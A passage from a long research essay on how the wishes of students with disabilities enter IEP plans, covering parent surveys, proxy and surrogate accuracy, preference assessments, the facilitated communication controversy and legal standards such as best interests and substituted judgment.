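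The most direct evidence on whose goals reach the page comes from Kurth and colleagues (2019), in *A Description of Parent Input in IEP Development*. They read the plans of 88 students with intellectual and developmental disabilities and checked whether each concern or priority parents had raised appeared in the plan's goals or its extra aids and services. Parents' concerns became goals or services only two thirds of the time.

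Neglect does not explain all of the missing third, since a team may have good reasons to turn down a request, or a teacher may deal with a small worry without writing it into a plan. But the true share could also be higher, because a study of documents can trace only the concerns that someone wrote down, and the school normally keeps the record. A worry that a father mentioned and nobody noted would not count as missing.

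A match also shows only that the plan addressed the subject of a concern. The concern Leo's father raised would count as a match because the plan has a goal about approaching classmates, whether or not Leo makes a friend. Two thirds is therefore better read as the share of concerns that got some response than as the share the plan fully met.

State auditors in Virginia found that half of the plans they reviewed lacked academic or functional goals, and a third did not describe the student's academic or functional needs (Wiley, Gibson and colleagues, *Advocating While Black*, 2026). The auditors blamed uneven knowledge of the rules among school staff.

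Kurth and colleagues traced the parents' concerns, not the students'. A similar study of students who can say what they want would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask each student before the meeting, then look for the answers in the plan.

### What parents say about power

In a 2016 online survey, Florida asked parents how satisfied they were with the decision-making at their child's latest IEP meeting and with the meeting's outcome. *Exploring Parent Perceptions of Shared Decision Making and Outcomes of IEP Meetings* (Morris, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) analyzes 614 written responses to these questions. Many parents wrote that the school made the decisions and that they had to fight for services. Some said staff had written the plan in advance, although the law bars schools from deciding it before the meeting. One parent wanted to be a partner and "not only there to sign the paper".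 Another compared the meeting to a mortgage closing because of all the forms.

Knowing the rules did not always help. A parent who described themselves as "very schooled" wrote that staff were upset to find that the parent knew the child's rights. Other parents preferred to follow the teachers' advice, and some praised meetings where staff had explained every option. A few thought their child's plan was inadequate but excused it because the staff lacked money or support from the district, problems that a better conversation at the meeting would not have solved.

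Comments like these show what can go wrong but not how often, since parents chose whether to write them. Larger surveys are more favorable. In 2018–19, about 79 percent of the Florida parents who answered the state's yearly survey agreed that the school gave them choices about services. In a Virginia survey of 1,573 parents described by Wiley and colleagues, 74 percent felt the team was receptive to their input. Yet nearly half of the Virginia parents also said something had kept them from participating fully. The most common reasons were work schedules (41 percent), too little time to review the plan beforehand (31 percent) and discomfort or frustration with how staff treated them or their child (26 percent).

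Favorable ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. In Goldstein's 1980 study, parents said they were satisfied regardless of what had happened at the meeting. A parent who expects only to listen and sign may be content with doing just that. In a 1978 survey, most professionals on planning teams also wanted parents to have a limited role, gathering and presenting information but not helping to plan the child's education.

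Wiley and colleagues interviewed 21 Black parents in Virginia who had sought special education for their children. Most described negative and frustrating dealings with school staff. The parents felt unheard at IEP meetings, said that schools did not carry out the plans, and reported racial discrimination and hostility. Many responded by paying for outside evaluations, hiring advocates, filing civil rights complaints, moving to other districts or taking their children out of school. Some lost time at work, and some reported anxiety and poor sleep. A few described good experiences, and schools granted some requests.

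Racial disparities in discipline help explain why an IEP meeting can feel unequal before it starts. Black students make up 27.5 percent of Virginia's students with disabilities but 52 percent of those suspended. A Black parent may be asking for help from people who have repeatedly suspended their child.

This study cannot measure how much race changes a parent's influence. It had no comparison group of white parents, and the researchers partnered with an organization that helps families in conflict with schools, which may have affected who took part. The Virginia survey was large enough to compare parents by race, but it did not report results by race, and its sample was not random. Earlier research on how parents see IEP meetings mainly covered white families. The interviews are good evidence that some Black parents face serious barriers, but the size of any racial gap in whose concerns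 reach the plan is still unknown.

The parents' proposals included hiring cultural liaisons, preferably from Black communities, to help with communication and disputes. They also wanted districts to make schools record, in a summary of the meeting, how each parent's concerns were incorporated into the goals. The second proposal would cost little and directly address the problem that Kurth and colleagues found. A school could still refuse a request, but it would have to do so in writing.

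### What gets people to say more

*Strategies to Increase Parent Participation in IEP Conferences* (Goldstein and Turnbull, 1982) was one of the first experiments to try to help parents take part in the meetings. Goldstein and Turnbull randomly divided 45 parents of children with learning disabilities into three equal groups. Before the meeting, the first group received questions about their goals for the child, followed by a phone call. At the second group's meetings, the school counselor acted as the parent's advocate. The third group had no extra help. Every thirty seconds, an observer noted who was speaking and on what topic.

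Parents with an advocate contributed significantly more than parents without help, but parents who had only received questions did not. The counselors acting as advocates introduced the parents, asked the first few questions, turned to the parents for their views and summed up at the end. Once a counselor had begun asking about the child's progress, parents started to ask questions too and to describe what they saw at home.

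Bernstein (2017) saw something similar in mock meetings. Before training, teachers addressed their questions to the whole group, and the parent had to decide whether to answer. After training, they asked the parent directly, and parents shared more. Parents often seem to have something to say and to be waiting for a sign that the others want to hear it. But the counselors in the 1982 trial worked for the school, so they may have been better placed to encourage parents to speak than to support them in a dispute.

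Parents in all three groups of that trial were equally satisfied and gave similar ratings of how much they had taken part, even though the advocate had changed what parents did. This is another reason to be careful with satisfaction surveys.

The best-known approach for students is the Self-Directed IEP, a set of lessons that teaches them to take part in and lead their own meetings. In *Increasing Student Participation in IEP Meetings*, Martin, Van Dycke and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 130 secondary students to the lessons or to a control group. Observers recorded 130 meetings with 764 team members, sampling the talk every ten seconds as in the earlier study. The lessons had a strong effect on how much of the time students talked and how often they started and led their meetings. Survey results after the meetings were consistent with the observers' findings.

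This is good evidence because random assignment makes it unlikely that the more talkative students happened to end up in the group that had the lessons. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions Used to Increase Adolescent IEP* (Sanderson and Goldman, 2020) combined six group studies of programs that teach students to speak up for themselves. Students in these programs also made significantly more contributions at their meetings than students in control groups.

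It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Woods, Martin and Humphrey (2013), in *The Difference a Year Makes*, noted that nobody had published a study of students at their second meeting after the Self-Directed IEP lessons. They followed one student with a learning disability from one year's meeting to the next. A single case can show what such a change might look like, but not whether it is typical.

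### Does more talk change the goals?

These trials show that students can learn to say more. Because the researchers counted talk, leadership and contributions, the trials do not show whether the students' plans contained different goals. The researchers also did not follow the students into adult life.

There are reasons to expect some effect on goals, since a student may know things that nobody else at the table knows. In an IRIS Center illustration written for teachers, a student called Nia prepares with her teacher for weeks and tells the team that she wants a career in fashion design, which the team adopts as her employment goal. In the actual meetings that Doronkin and colleagues analyzed, students also stated needs, but the adults passed over some of them. The lessons mainly train the student, although what happens after the student speaks depends on the adults.

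A trial could settle the question by recording each student's wishes privately before the lessons begin. After the meetings, raters who did not know which students had taken the lessons would look for those wishes in the plans. If more of the trained students' wishes appeared than the other students', the extra talk would have changed the plans as well as the meetings.

The evidence that taking part in meetings helps students later in life is weaker. *Facilitating Student led IEPs*, a set of training slides from OSSE, the education agency of Washington, D.C., states that students who take an active part in their meetings are more likely to have a job or be in higher education after they graduate. Their participation may not be the cause. In Sanderson and Goldman's parent survey, attendance and participation were related to the student's level of functioning, time spent in regular classes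 and whether the parent expected the child to earn a standard diploma. All of these probably improve a student's chances of finding work anyway.

The lessons may be worth teaching even if they never raise employment, because a sixteen-year-old has a good claim to understand a meeting about his own future and to disagree with what adults propose there. But a school cannot assume that students' wishes are shaping their goals just because students talk more at the meetings.

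### Students who do not speak

Most of this research concerns students who can talk fairly easily. The 1980 observations covered children with mild learning problems. The three-year survey covered students with mild to moderate disabilities, and the meetings that Doronkin and colleagues analyzed were for students with learning disabilities. Sanderson and Goldman end their meta-analysis by calling for better research on students with more severe disabilities. Kurth and colleagues studied plans for students with intellectual and developmental disabilities, but tracked only what the students' parents wanted.

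The usual measure, counting who talks, works poorly for a student without speech. An observer may record nothing for a girl who smiles at one picture and pushes another away, though she has told the team something. To count such signals, the observer would have to decide what they meant, which is much harder than noting who is speaking.

Schools may also expect less of these students. The University of Nebraska's *Encouraging Self-Advocacy through Student-Led IEP Meetings*, a textbook for teachers, suggests that teacher-led meetings might be more common for young children and students with greater needs, who may have difficulty expressing their preferences, though it still recommends involving them. Teacher-led meetings are understandable in these cases, but they give the students whose wishes are hardest to discover the fewest chances to show them.

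Some of them can take part. In another IRIS Center training example, Jeremy, a ninth grader who uses a communication device, opens his meeting with slides about his strengths and his love of animals. His teacher reminds the others to give him time to answer. The IRIS Center also reports that students with significant disabilities who lead their own meetings become better at directing their own lives and learn more about life after school.

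The IRIS Center advises teachers to make sure that a student's communication device contains the words the student will need at the meeting. An adult who chooses those words also limits what the student can ask for. A student whose device has words for three jobs can choose among them but may have no way to name a fourth.

Other students come to the meeting without a device or any other reliable way to communicate. Some of their plans, like those in the earlier study of young autistic children, do not even include a goal for learning one. Until these students can communicate reliably, their wishes can enter the plan only if an adult notices and correctly understands them.

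## How accurately can others tell what a person wants?

A parent or teacher usually speaks for a student who cannot communicate reliably. To measure how often these adults are right about what the student wants, researchers need something to compare their answers with. Most researchers therefore study people who can speak for themselves, putting the same questions separately to the person and to a proxy who answers on their behalf, then comparing the answers. As a result, nearly all the evidence on proxies comes from people who don't need one.

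### Predicting a relative's medical choices

The largest body of this research concerns medical decisions. When a patient is in a coma or has advanced dementia, doctors in most American states turn to a relative or to someone the patient chose earlier. This surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a rule called substituted judgment. Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma whether the surrogate chose correctly, so they ask people who can still make decisions to imagine being in that position.

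*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, quoted in the same researchers' *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), a stroke leaves the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking. Patients said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and surrogates guessed their answers. Over all the scenarios, surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed treatment beforehand. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than the surrogates.

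Even 68 percent overstates how much surrogates know about the individual, because in many scenarios most people want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports that 97.5 percent of 200 patients said that after a stroke they would want tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, rather than no treatment. Their surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96 percent of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed "yes" for every patient.

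Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the tPA scenario, patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 percent of the time. By chance alone, they would agree in 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 of cases, or about 95.1 percent. They actually agreed in 96.0 percent, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. That was the highest value for any of the study's four choices, although surrogates and patients agreed 76.5 percent of the time overall. The lowest was −0.02, for a choice about joining a clinical trial, where patients were more divided and surrogates agreed with them about as often as chance would predict.

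In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that uses only a patient's prognosis. It predicts that anyone will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time. These scenarios were easier than average, which probably explains why the surrogates beat their usual 68 percent. The tie does not prove that knowing the patient is useless, since surrogates may have been right about some unusual patients whom the rule got wrong, and wrong about some ordinary ones. Still, someone who has been married to the patient for decades would expect to do better than a rule based only on prognosis.

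Newer reviews are not much more encouraging. *Accuracy in Surrogate End-of-Life Medical Decision-Making* (Spalding, 2021) examined 25 studies and found generally poor agreement, though the quality of the methods varied. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) collected studies in which surrogates predicted what someone would want in a state such as dementia. Their accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71 percent.

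People also tend to overestimate how well they know each other. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 or over whose partners had answered the same questions. More than 80 percent felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. Yet when they rated how important each of 11 wishes was to their partner on a four-point scale, they gave their partner's exact answer for only 5.1 on average. They got the direction right for 8.6. Those who felt sure were more likely to be right, so a proxy's confidence is some evidence of accuracy, but weaker evidence than the proxy thinks.

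Some of the errors are systematic. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. In a study that Clayton and colleagues describe, caregivers of people with cognitive impairment generally knew which values mattered to the person but underestimated the importance of 16 of 24 values. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compares the priorities of 218 patients and their families. Eighty-eight percent of the patients and 65 percent of the relatives chose independence in daily life, while 37 percent of the patients and 52 percent of the relatives chose living longer. A relative who falls back on their own priorities will therefore tend to keep the patient alive longer and give less weight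 to the patient's independence.

It is less clear whether talking helps. The 2006 review found no benefit, and neither did two later analyses of 2,750 couples in Clayton and colleagues' table. But two of the studies in that table link detailed conversations to better predictions, and in a third, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. In an experiment with only 14 pairs, all the surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. Perhaps many couples talk about "not being a vegetable" while picturing different conditions. If so, discussing specific conditions would help a surrogate more than talking for longer.

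### Rating another person's life

An IEP team needs to know how a student feels, which is different from predicting whether he would accept a breathing machine. Leo's father believes that his son is lonely, but he can only infer this from what Leo does. In the most closely related research, a person with an intellectual disability and a proxy both fill in questionnaires about the person's quality of life.

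Berástegui, Santos and Suárez (2021), in *The reporters' agreement in assessing the quality of life of young people*, gave such a questionnaire to 119 students with intellectual disabilities at a university program in Madrid, and to one relative of each. The students lived with their families, and their average age was 21. Each area of life had nine items, so scores could range from 9 to 36. The last column gives the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every relative gave the same score as the student and near 0 if the two scores were almost unrelated.

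| Area of life | Students' average | Relatives' average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | 27.2 | 26.5 | 0.27 |
| Rights | 28.6 | 30.9 | 0.12 |
| Emotional well-being | 29.0 | 29.4 | 0.18 |
| Social inclusion | 29.1 | 29.8 | 0.13 |
| Personal growth | 29.4 | 28.4 | 0.32 |
| Relationships | 29.2 | 28.1 | 0.28 |
| Material well-being | 31.9 | 32.9 | 0.12 |
| Physical well-being | 31.1 | 32.6 | 0.22 |

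The averages were close, and the difference in overall quality of life was not significant, but agreement within pairs was poor. An agency that surveyed only relatives would get a roughly accurate picture of these students as a group, but a team that relied on one relative to plan for one student could badly misjudge that student.

The students rated their relationships and their control over their lives higher than their relatives did. Berástegui and colleagues suggest that relatives underestimate some friendships because they are not there when the young people are with their friends, just as Leo's father is not at recess. The relatives thought the students' rights were better respected than the students did, perhaps because relatives do not experience the unequal treatment themselves.

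Some of this disagreement may come from the students' answers. They filled in the questionnaire as a group and left a fair number of items blank, and their answers on physical well-being were not very consistent with one another. Some people with intellectual disabilities also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Self-report is still the best available standard for how someone feels, but it contains errors, and a proxy could match those errors only by luck.

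Two other studies found much better agreement. McVilly, Burton-Smith and Davidson (2000), in *Concurrence between subject and proxy ratings of quality of life*, compared ratings by 24 people with mild intellectual disabilities with those of a parent or support worker. Agreement was high, and proxies rarely rated too high or too low. *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults* reports correlations between self and proxy ratings in a group of Irish adults of 0.91 for independence, 0.71 for social participation and 0.69 for well-being. A larger study, *Self and proxy rating of quality of life in adults* (2010), found moderate associations among 614 adults at six centers in different countries. Jacinto, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Quality of Life in Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*, found no area in which 21 adults in a Portuguese institution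 agreed with their proxies.

Differences in method explain part of this spread. A correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even if every proxy scores the person's life two points too low. That may be why the Irish adults' scores correlated best with their proxies' scores on independence, while *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a 2023 review, found that the two sides differ most on independence. Younger adults in that review often felt that their caregivers were holding them back, and caregivers are poorly placed to notice this.

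Proxies are generally most accurate about things they can see and when they spend a lot of time with the person. Scott and Havercamp (2018), in *Comparisons of self and proxy report on health-related factors*, asked 90 adults to choose their own proxy. The two reports were related for general health, but results were mixed for stress, social support and, surprisingly, physical activity, which a caregiver can observe. PSSRU, a British social care research unit, notes that agreement is also higher when the person's health is very good or very poor. According to studies that Berástegui and colleagues cite, a proxy's day-to-day closeness to the person matters more than whether the proxy is a relative or a professional.

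When proxies are wrong, they more often rate the person's life too low than too high. To correct this, some researchers have asked proxies to answer as the person would rather than give their own opinion. Several studies of people with intellectual disabilities found that this brings proxies' answers closer to the person's own. But in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, a 2024 study of 63 aged care residents, relatives rated the residents' lives lower than the residents did under both instructions. An IEP team that hears only from proxies may therefore try to fix a part of the child's life that the child is content with.

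Very little of this research covers people who depend on a proxy for almost everything. Webb, Cuskelly and Owen (2024), in *The use of proxy measurement of internal states*, searched 17 years of studies on proxies and the inner states of people with intellectual disabilities and found conflicting results and weak methods. According to Webb's slides on the review, only two studies included people with severe or profound disabilities. Ballard and Chapman (2026), in *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility*, found no agreed definition of a good or poor quality of life for adults with profound disabilities, so it is unclear what a proxy would need to get right. In the studies they reviewed, 78 percent of the proxies were care staff and 18 percent were relatives.

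A person may be able to answer a better question, which is worth checking before turning to a proxy. *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life* reports on a questionnaire translated into simple sign language for deaf adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities. Sixty-one percent of those interviewed twice understood it well. The adults' answers matched their answers on a second questionnaire, but none of three sets of proxy ratings did.

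### Watching what a person chooses

In a preference assessment, staff repeatedly offer a person things and infer preferences from what they approach, choose or keep using, rather than from other people's opinions of them. Researchers have counted pointing or reaching as signs of preference in some people with profound disabilities, and looking toward an item, smiling or laughing in others (Spevak et al., 2008).

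In the simplest preference assessment, staff present one item at a time. But many people approach nearly everything, so this shows what they will accept and little about what they like best. In 1992, Wayne Fisher and colleagues published a version in which the person chooses between two items. Suppose a school wants to know which of six things a girl who doesn't speak prefers: music, yogurt, a ball, a picture book, a light toy or a vibrating cushion. She first tries each one. A teacher then puts two of them in front of her, lets her have whichever she reaches for, and takes the other away. If she reaches for both, the teacher blocks the reach and offers the pair again.

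The teacher goes through every possible pair. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six items make 15 trials, and each item appears in five. If the girl takes the music in four of its five trials, the music scores 80 percent, which researchers usually count as a strong preference. The teacher also varies which item is on the left, because a girl who always reaches with her left hand could otherwise seem to prefer whatever is there.

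The teacher might then check the result by giving her a switch that plays the music and seeing whether she presses it more often than when the switch does nothing. An item that makes people repeat what they did to get it is called a reinforcer.

Green, Reid and colleagues (1988), in *Identifying reinforcers for persons with profound handicaps*, tested whether staff knew what the people in their care liked. They presented items one at a time to seven people with profound disabilities and recorded which ones each person approached. The results did not match what staff said those people liked. When the researchers used the items as rewards in teaching, those that people had consistently approached tended to work, but those that only staff had rated highly did not.

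Seven people is a small group, but Green and colleagues (1991) found the same mismatch in a later series of experiments. The preferences they observed also tended to last. Caregivers in these experiments did sometimes suggest a favorite thing that was missing from the researchers' standard set of 12. People who know someone well seem better at suggesting what to try than at predicting what the person will choose.

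The test closest to an IEP came in 1999, when Dennis Reid, Jane Everson and Carolyn Green examined person-centered plans for people with profound multiple disabilities. To make these plans, people who know someone well meet to describe what that person enjoys and the life they might want. The researchers offered each person items that their plan listed as preferences. People readily approached some items, but they showed only moderate interest in others or avoided them. A study published the next year ran the test during people's daily routines and again found mismatches with the plans. The planning teams were sincere and had taken more trouble than most IEP teams can, so the errors are harder to blame on neglect.

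Preference assessment works least well for people who have the fewest other ways to express what they want. In 1996, Mark Ivancic and Jon Bailey tested people with profound multiple disabilities, some of whom had made little progress in years of training. None of those who had made little progress responded to any reward. As a group, they also moved less than the others and differed in how long they took to respond. The researchers could not tell whether these people had no strong preferences among the items or could not show them. *Preferences and Reinforcers for Students With Profound Multiple Disabilities* (2001) still described limits to what such procedures could identify for people with these disabilities.

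Even a clear result shows only a narrow preference. If the girl takes music over yogurt in every trial, she prefers music to yogurt at that time of day, perhaps soon after lunch. If nobody has offered her swimming, her choices cannot show that she would like it best. They also don't show what she would give up for music or where she wants to live at 25. Someone who chooses sweets every time may still value being healthy, as most adults with a weakness for sweets do.

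A team can learn more about a student's larger preferences, such as what work to do or whether to have company, by letting the student try the options. A student might spend a week in a greenhouse and a week in a mailroom, then choose which to return to. For Leo, staff could put out the same train set in two places, one where he would play alone and one beside a classmate. If he kept going to the classmate, that would give some support to his father's belief that he wants company. If he played alone, staff would need to rule out noise or an unfriendly classmate before deciding that he prefers solitude. This takes longer than asking his father, but it gives Leo a way to show if his father is mistaken.

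### When a helper holds the hand or the board

Many nonspeaking people type or select pictures without physical help, and nobody doubts that the messages are theirs. In facilitated communication, however, a helper, called a facilitator, supports the person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points to letters. Rosemary Crossley, an Australian educator, developed the method in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University popularized it in the United States from about 1990. People whom schools had treated as severely intellectually disabled appeared to be writing full sentences about their feelings and plans. If the messages were theirs, most of the difficulty of relying on proxies would disappear.

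To find out whether the person or the facilitator was writing, researchers gave them different information. In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a study of 12 autistic people and nine facilitators at a center in New York State. In the main test, each person and facilitator saw a picture of an everyday object, and neither could see the other's. The pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. The person then typed the name of the picture with the facilitator's support.

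The typed answers were correct only when the person and the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, nobody typed the name of the object they had seen, and some answers named the object in the facilitator's picture. Other researchers used message passing, in which the person sees or does something while the facilitator is out of the room, then types about it when the facilitator returns. Ralf Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the controlled studies in 2014 and concluded that the facilitators had written the messages. A follow-up review by Bronwyn Hemsley and colleagues in 2018 found no new evidence against that conclusion.

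Most facilitators believed that the messages came from the person they were helping. In the early 1990s, Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, helped a teenage girl type messages that accused the girl's family of sexual abuse. The authorities removed the girl from her home. Howard Shane, a communication specialist, then tested the pair with pictures. When the girl saw a key and Boynton saw a cup, the typed answer was "cup". Boynton, who later wrote that the results had shocked her, gave up the method and became one of its best-known critics.

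The usual explanation is the ideomotor effect, in which people make small movements without noticing, as users of a Ouija board do. A facilitator who expects a certain word may guide the hand toward the next letter and feel the hand moving by itself. Cheryl Burgess and colleagues reproduced this in 1998 with college students, who learned the method and then helped a woman who was secretly working with the researchers. Most of them typed answers that matched what the researchers had told them about her, and most believed that at least some of the words were hers. Daniel Wegner and colleagues found something similar in 2003 when they asked volunteers to rest their fingers on a partner's and sense the partner's answers to simple questions. The partner could not hear the questions, but the volunteers produced many correct answers and gave the partner some of the credit.

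Defenders of the method reply that a test can make people anxious, and that some autistic people have trouble finding a word on demand. They also point to a 1996 study by Donald Cardinal and colleagues, in which some of the 43 students, after weeks of practice, typed words that their facilitators had not seen. Critics answered that the study's controls were looser than those of the studies with negative results. Defenders also cite a few people who began with a facilitator and later learned to type without anyone touching them.

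Anxiety could well explain why someone who is shown a key fails to name it, but not why the answer is "cup" when the facilitator was shown a cup. This is the best evidence in the dispute, because a person who was only nervous or lost for words would have no way of knowing what the facilitator saw. Some users later learned to type independently, which shows that they had abilities others had missed. It does not show who wrote their earlier messages, or who writes the messages of people who still need support.

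In newer methods, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper holds up a letter board and the person points to it, usually without being touched. This removes the most obvious way of steering the person, but the helper can still influence the answer by moving the board slightly, leaning, changing tone or deciding when a word is finished. In 2019, Schlosser and colleagues looked for studies of the Rapid Prompting Method sound enough to review and found none.

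The best evidence for the letter boards comes from eye tracking. In 2020, Vikram Jaswal and colleagues at the University of Virginia used head-mounted cameras to record where nine nonspeaking autistic people looked as they answered questions on a board. The participants pointed to about one letter a second, made few spelling errors, and looked at most letters about half a second before pointing to them. They also slowed down where fluent typists do, such as at the start of a word. Jaswal's group argued that a helper could hardly signal one letter out of 26 every second, and that the users were therefore choosing the letters themselves.

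Critics such as Katharine Beals, a linguist, objected that the helpers held the boards and could hear the questions. Anyone would look at a letter before touching it, whether the letter was their own idea or a response to a cue they had learned over years of practice. The researchers could have settled much of this by asking about something only the user had seen, but they did not. In a later study, Jaswal and colleagues had nonspeaking autistic people tap flashing letters on a tablet. Many were faster when the letters spelled a sentence than when the order was meaningless. No helper held the tablet, so this is good evidence that more nonspeaking people know how to spell than most professionals assume, though it does not show who composes a message on a board.

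In 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, the main professional body for American speech therapists, called facilitated communication "a discredited technique that should not be used". In a separate statement that year, it advised against rapid prompting because users come to depend on the helper's prompts and the method lacks scientific support. It also warned against assuming that words produced this way are the disabled person's own. The American Psychological Association had called facilitated communication unproven in 1994. Some disability advocates and many families oppose these positions, arguing that such advice cuts people off from the only method that works for them.

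That is a serious loss if the messages are real. If they are not, the helper's words replace whatever the person was showing by other means, and the school may stop teaching a method that the person could use alone. A short blinded test would usually show whether the messages are real, so it is hard to justify relying on a board for years without one.

### Changing only what the person knows

The picture test works because it changes only what the person knows. If the girl sees a key instead of a ball, her message should change from "ball" to "key", whatever her helper has seen, if the message is her own. By the same reasoning, an observed choice or proxy report has some other source if it stays the same when only the person's information or experience changes.

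A simple form of this check is to switch the sides of the items in a paired-choice assessment. If the teacher moves the music from left to right and the girl reaches for it there, she is choosing the music, but if she keeps reaching left, she is choosing a side. The teacher should also avoid looking at the item they expect her to pick, since a glance could guide her much as a facilitator's hand does.

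Proxy reports are harder to check because parents can report only what they have noticed. Across many people, kappa can partly show whether surrogates' predictions vary with patients' wishes. In the stroke scenarios, they hardly did. For a more direct test of one child's proxy, school staff could note each day how Leo's recess had gone without telling his father, who would write down that evening whether he thought Leo had had a good day. After a month, they could compare the two lists. If the father could tell good days from bad ones, the team would have a reason to trust his reading of Leo's moods. If not, they might need to find someone else who could, perhaps the aide. I know of no school that does this, but it would take little effort.

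Passing such a test gives limited assurance. Someone who can name a picture on a letter board may still have a helper who fills out their longer sentences, and sentence-completion software could do the same. A father who recognizes a bad day may be wrong about its cause. A single failure does not prove much either, especially if the person was tired or did not understand the task. Researchers therefore use many trials and first check that the person can do the task when they and their helper have the same information.

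Such tests cannot be used for some wishes. They require a fact that Leo knows and his father doesn't, and Leo doesn't yet know whether he will want to live alone at 30. The team can only try smaller versions of that life with him, such as a night away from home, and watch what he does when he has the chance to do it again.

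## What should someone who speaks for another aim at?

Even a parent who reads a child's wishes correctly has to decide how much those wishes should count. Suppose Tess is 17, can say about twenty words and points to pictures on a board without help. Her parents and teachers have found her a placement in a hospital laundry, where she would fold towels two mornings a week and might later get a paid job. On the first morning she folded for an hour. Every time since then, she has sat down on the sidewalk outside the hospital, and at school she pushes the picture of the laundry off the table. Her team agrees that she doesn't want to go in, but they disagree about whether that is enough reason to end the placement.

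IDEA requires the team to consider Tess's preferences when it plans for her life after school, but does not specify how much weight to give them. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several standards, mostly for medical decisions, and these lead to different answers about the laundry.

### What is good for Tess, and what she would have chosen

Under the best interests rule, the team should choose whatever is best for Tess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, courts have traditionally applied this rule by asking what a reasonable person would want. They consider general goods, such as comfort and the development of a person's abilities, because they have mostly used the rule when they knew little about the patient's own values.

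Tess's parents can make a good case for the placement on these terms. A job would bring her money, company and a reason to leave the house. She has never had these, so she cannot compare them with her mornings at school. Her distress counts against the placement, but only as one drawback among others, much as a child's fear counts against a visit to the dentist.

The danger is that general goods leave proxies plenty of room to apply their own values. In 2007 a federal appeals court considered how officials in Washington, D.C. should make medical decisions for people with intellectual disabilities who had never had the legal capacity to decide for themselves. It held that officials should follow a good-faith view of the patient's best interests, not the patient's known wishes. McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, object that the court treated the patients' clearly expressed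 wishes about surgery as irrelevant.

The rule does not have to work this way. In *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, Barclay (2024) points out that doing what people want is very often the best way to promote their good. Some newer laws incorporate this idea. In the Australian state of Victoria, a guardian must give effect to the person's will and preferences as far as practicable, unless this would cause serious harm. Tess's parents would have trouble justifying overriding her wishes under that test, since missing a work placement is hardly a serious harm.

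Under substituted judgment, a representative instead tries to make the choice Tess would make if she could. This works best for people who once had settled views. Bailly (2026), in *Disability Law*, describes the case of Brother Fox, a member of a Catholic order in New York who lost consciousness permanently during surgery. He had told his community that he would not want doctors to keep him alive in that state. In 1981 New York's highest court held that his representative could have the respirator removed.

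Relatives often guess wrong even about people like him, but at least there is a correct answer. Tess has never shown anyone how she would weigh a wage against a noisy room, and may never have compared the two. To apply the standard, her team must imagine a Tess who understands the options. If they also imagine her able to reason about careers, they are imagining someone with different abilities, who might want to be a nurse and have no interest in towels. As McCarthy and Howard argue, there is no reason to think this imaginary person would share the real Tess's values.

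Courts have run into the same difficulty. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to order chemotherapy for Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with profound intellectual disabilities and a blood cancer. The court tried to work out what he would have wanted, but to do so it had to imagine a competent Saikewicz who took into account that the real one could not understand the treatment or cooperate with it.

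John Storar, a 52-year-old with profound intellectual disabilities, was dying of bladder cancer. He was having blood transfusions about every eight days, and staff had to restrain him for them. His mother, who knew him better than anyone, believed that he wanted them to stop, and the trial court agreed. New York's highest court reversed the decision. It refused to ask what he would want if he were competent, calling the question "unrealistic", and treated him in law as an infant. It dismissed his dislike of the transfusions as what one would expect from someone with an infant's mind.

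There was a serious case for continuing the transfusions, because they gave Storar the energy to walk, run and feed himself. The court was also right that the hypothetical question had no good answer, but that did not justify giving so little weight to his actual reaction. Tess's team can likewise stop asking what an imaginary Tess would choose and still pay attention to how she reacts on the sidewalk.

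New York has since put both wishes and best interests into its laws, but ranks them differently for different people. Under a 2002 law, guardians of people with intellectual disabilities must decide by the person's best interests and also consider the person's wishes when they can learn them. Under a 2010 law, decisions for most other patients must follow the patient's wishes, and best interests apply only if nobody can discover those wishes. Bailly reports a proposal to apply the 2010 law's ranking to everyone. Its critics fear that people with developmental disabilities would lose a guardian's special duty to advocate for them.

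### Keeping her future open

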